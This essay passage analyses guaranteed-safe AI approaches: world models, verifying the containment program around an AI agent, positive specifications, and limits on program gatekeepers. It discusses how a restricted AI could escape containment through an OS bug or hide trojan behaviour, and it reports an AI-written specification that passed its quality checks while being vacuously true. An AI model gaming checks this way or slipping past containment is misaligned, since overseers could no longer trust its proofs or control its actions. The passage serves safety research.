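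Critics have focused on the world model. One asked how anybody would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that an AI will not exploit it. Another, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, complained that its supporters use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is necessary.

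A co-author of the framework has conceded much of this. The approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and it doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people decide. It suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Models of these systems must be sound but needn't be precise. For example, a model can set a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature.

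*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating people similarly, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for all of them. This works well when people can affect the system only in narrow ways. For example, a model of a power grid can let every household draw any amount of power from zero up to what its main fuse allows. The model then holds whatever people decide to do, and it can still be useful because the fuses keep the set of behaviours small. Nothing comparable limits what a person can do after reading a chemistry answer. Any set of behaviours broad enough to be sound includes harmful ones, and a narrower set relies on a guess about what people will do.

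The framework's developers also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that other people can check them. This is a good reason to write down even a poor model. They argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give people a model that they can read and audit. And when someone misuses an AI's output, that person supplies the plan, so the AI may not have planned anything.

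### Guarding the boundary

The household fuse limits what people can do without any model of their minds, and some researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the ordinary program that stands between the AI and the outside world, rather than the AI itself. This program accepts only a fixed set of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, which may choose any action of these types at any time.

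A property is called boundary-enforceable if it refers only to the actions, the details that come with them, the system's state, and the events at the boundary. It must not depend on the meaning of what the AI writes. For example, "The agent reads files only from its own folder" qualifies.

Their theorem connects an abstract model of the program with its implementation:

1. Prove that the abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
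2. Prove that every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the abstract model, and that the policy carries over from one to the other.
3. It follows that every boundary event the implementation produces obeys the policy, whatever the AI does.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, with four types of action. They proved that the program permits reading only inside a configured folder, calls only the tools on a list, and stops after a set number of steps. A more capable AI doesn't weaken the proof, but it depends on every external effect passing through the verified program, so a bug in the operating system could let the AI bypass that program. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees very little.

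An AI wrote the specifications and proofs in this project, and one of its specifications passed all three quality checks even though its safety property applied to nothing. The template for the property had no field for the effect that mattered in one of the test programs. When the AI had seen the program's code, it left the corresponding field empty, so the property was trivially true.

A restricted AI has an even narrower interface than PocketFlow, because its only action is to submit a design with a proof. Boundary verification can therefore establish that nothing else leaves the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that securing just what people can formally define already removes many of the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. This holds for the AI's own actions, but not for what people do with a design the AI was supposed to deliver. Moon and Varshney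 exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the output means. Whether a design enables harm also depends on what the output means.

### Specifying what a system should do

Any list of harms may be incomplete. Adam Chlipala, a developer of Granite, argued in 2026 that we often don't need one, because a specification of what a system should do also excludes attacks that nobody has thought of.

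His main example is code injection, in which an attacker tricks a system into running the attacker's own program. There are many ways to do this, and attackers keep inventing more. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could run any program inside the service could make it answer 0. A proof that the answer is always positive therefore rules out every such vulnerability, even though attacks don't appear in the specification. This includes vulnerabilities that an attacker would have used to take over the service quietly while keeping its answers right, because the same attacker could have made it answer 0.

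A blog post from the Computing Community Consortium makes the same argument for a program that finds the shortest route between two places. We could prove that it returns the shortest route, or merely that it returns a list of places on the map. A vulnerability that gave an attacker control of the program would make both claims false. Chlipala extends the argument to tampering with stored data, sensors and training data. If a component matters to the system's job, an attacker who controls it can make the system violate its specification.

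*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a further reason to specify what to accept. A gatekeeper reads programs and must admit only those that never perform a forbidden action. One program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote, is true. He proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can admit all safe programs and no others. He also proves that a gatekeeper can still have a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse.

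This limitation matters little for a restricted AI, because if a safe program is rejected for lack of a proof, the AI can write another. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, undecidable cases turned out to be a problem that adversaries create and typical programs don't have. An AI gains nothing by creating an undecidable case if the gatekeeper accepts only programs with proofs.

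Chlipala's argument has two limits. First, it rules out only attackers who gain enough control to violate the specification, so a weak specification can miss a partial takeover. For example, the weaker specification would still hold if an attacker could choose which positive number the service returns but could not make it return 0. Second, the argument concerns outsiders who subvert a finished system, whereas a restricted AI is the designer and can, without subverting anything, add behaviour that the specification leaves open, as a trojan's author does.

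Positive specification works almost perfectly for a multiplier. An engineer can require that the result appear a fixed number of cycles after the request, that it equal the product of the inputs, and that every output pin have a stated value at all times. This leaves the AI no freedom in the chip's digital behaviour, so it can't hide a trigger that changes the outputs. The specification doesn't restrict whether people use the multiplier in a hospital scanner or a missile. But people can already buy multipliers, so another ordinary one adds almost nothing to what a missile builder can do. A much faster one might add more, and its proof of correctness would be the same.

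Timing is the exception that Chlipala himself mentions. The early-exit PIN checker and Spectre both leaked secrets without violating their specifications, because those specifications left out timing. The argument covers only the kinds of behaviour that the specification includes.

Positive specification can still deal with timing once engineers know that it matters, and they don't have to list the attacks. Granite requires a processor's timing to depend only on stated public information, which rules out both known timing attacks and ones that nobody has invented.

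Proving a molecule safe is much harder. A drug company can specify that a molecule should attach firmly to a certain protein, dissolve in water and stay stable for two years. A poison can meet all these requirements, because they only cover what the molecule should do. The multiplier's specification excluded extra behaviour because the engineer could list every output pin, but nobody can make an equivalent list for a molecule, which can interact with anything in the body. The company could add the requirement that the molecule does nothing else, but proving it would take a model of everything else in the body. Even a correct proof wouldn't rule out harm, because many medicines are poisonous at a high dose, and the user chooses the dose.

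Conservative rules are possible for some of these dangers. The co-author who conceded the point about chatbots suggests one for viruses. A checker would compare every protein that a DNA sequence codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pairing might help a virus enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it is better for such a rule to be too strict than too loose. Nobody has the models to apply it yet.

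A co-author of *Provably safe systems* later explained that the paper's DNA synthesis machines wouldn't have to determine which sequences are safe, because a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machines would refuse all others. Engineers could verify such a machine with ordinary methods, and it would protect against an AI that tried to order a dangerous sequence. But the board would still have to judge each sequence by other means, and until it did, the list would exclude any new sequence, which is the kind people would want the AI to design.
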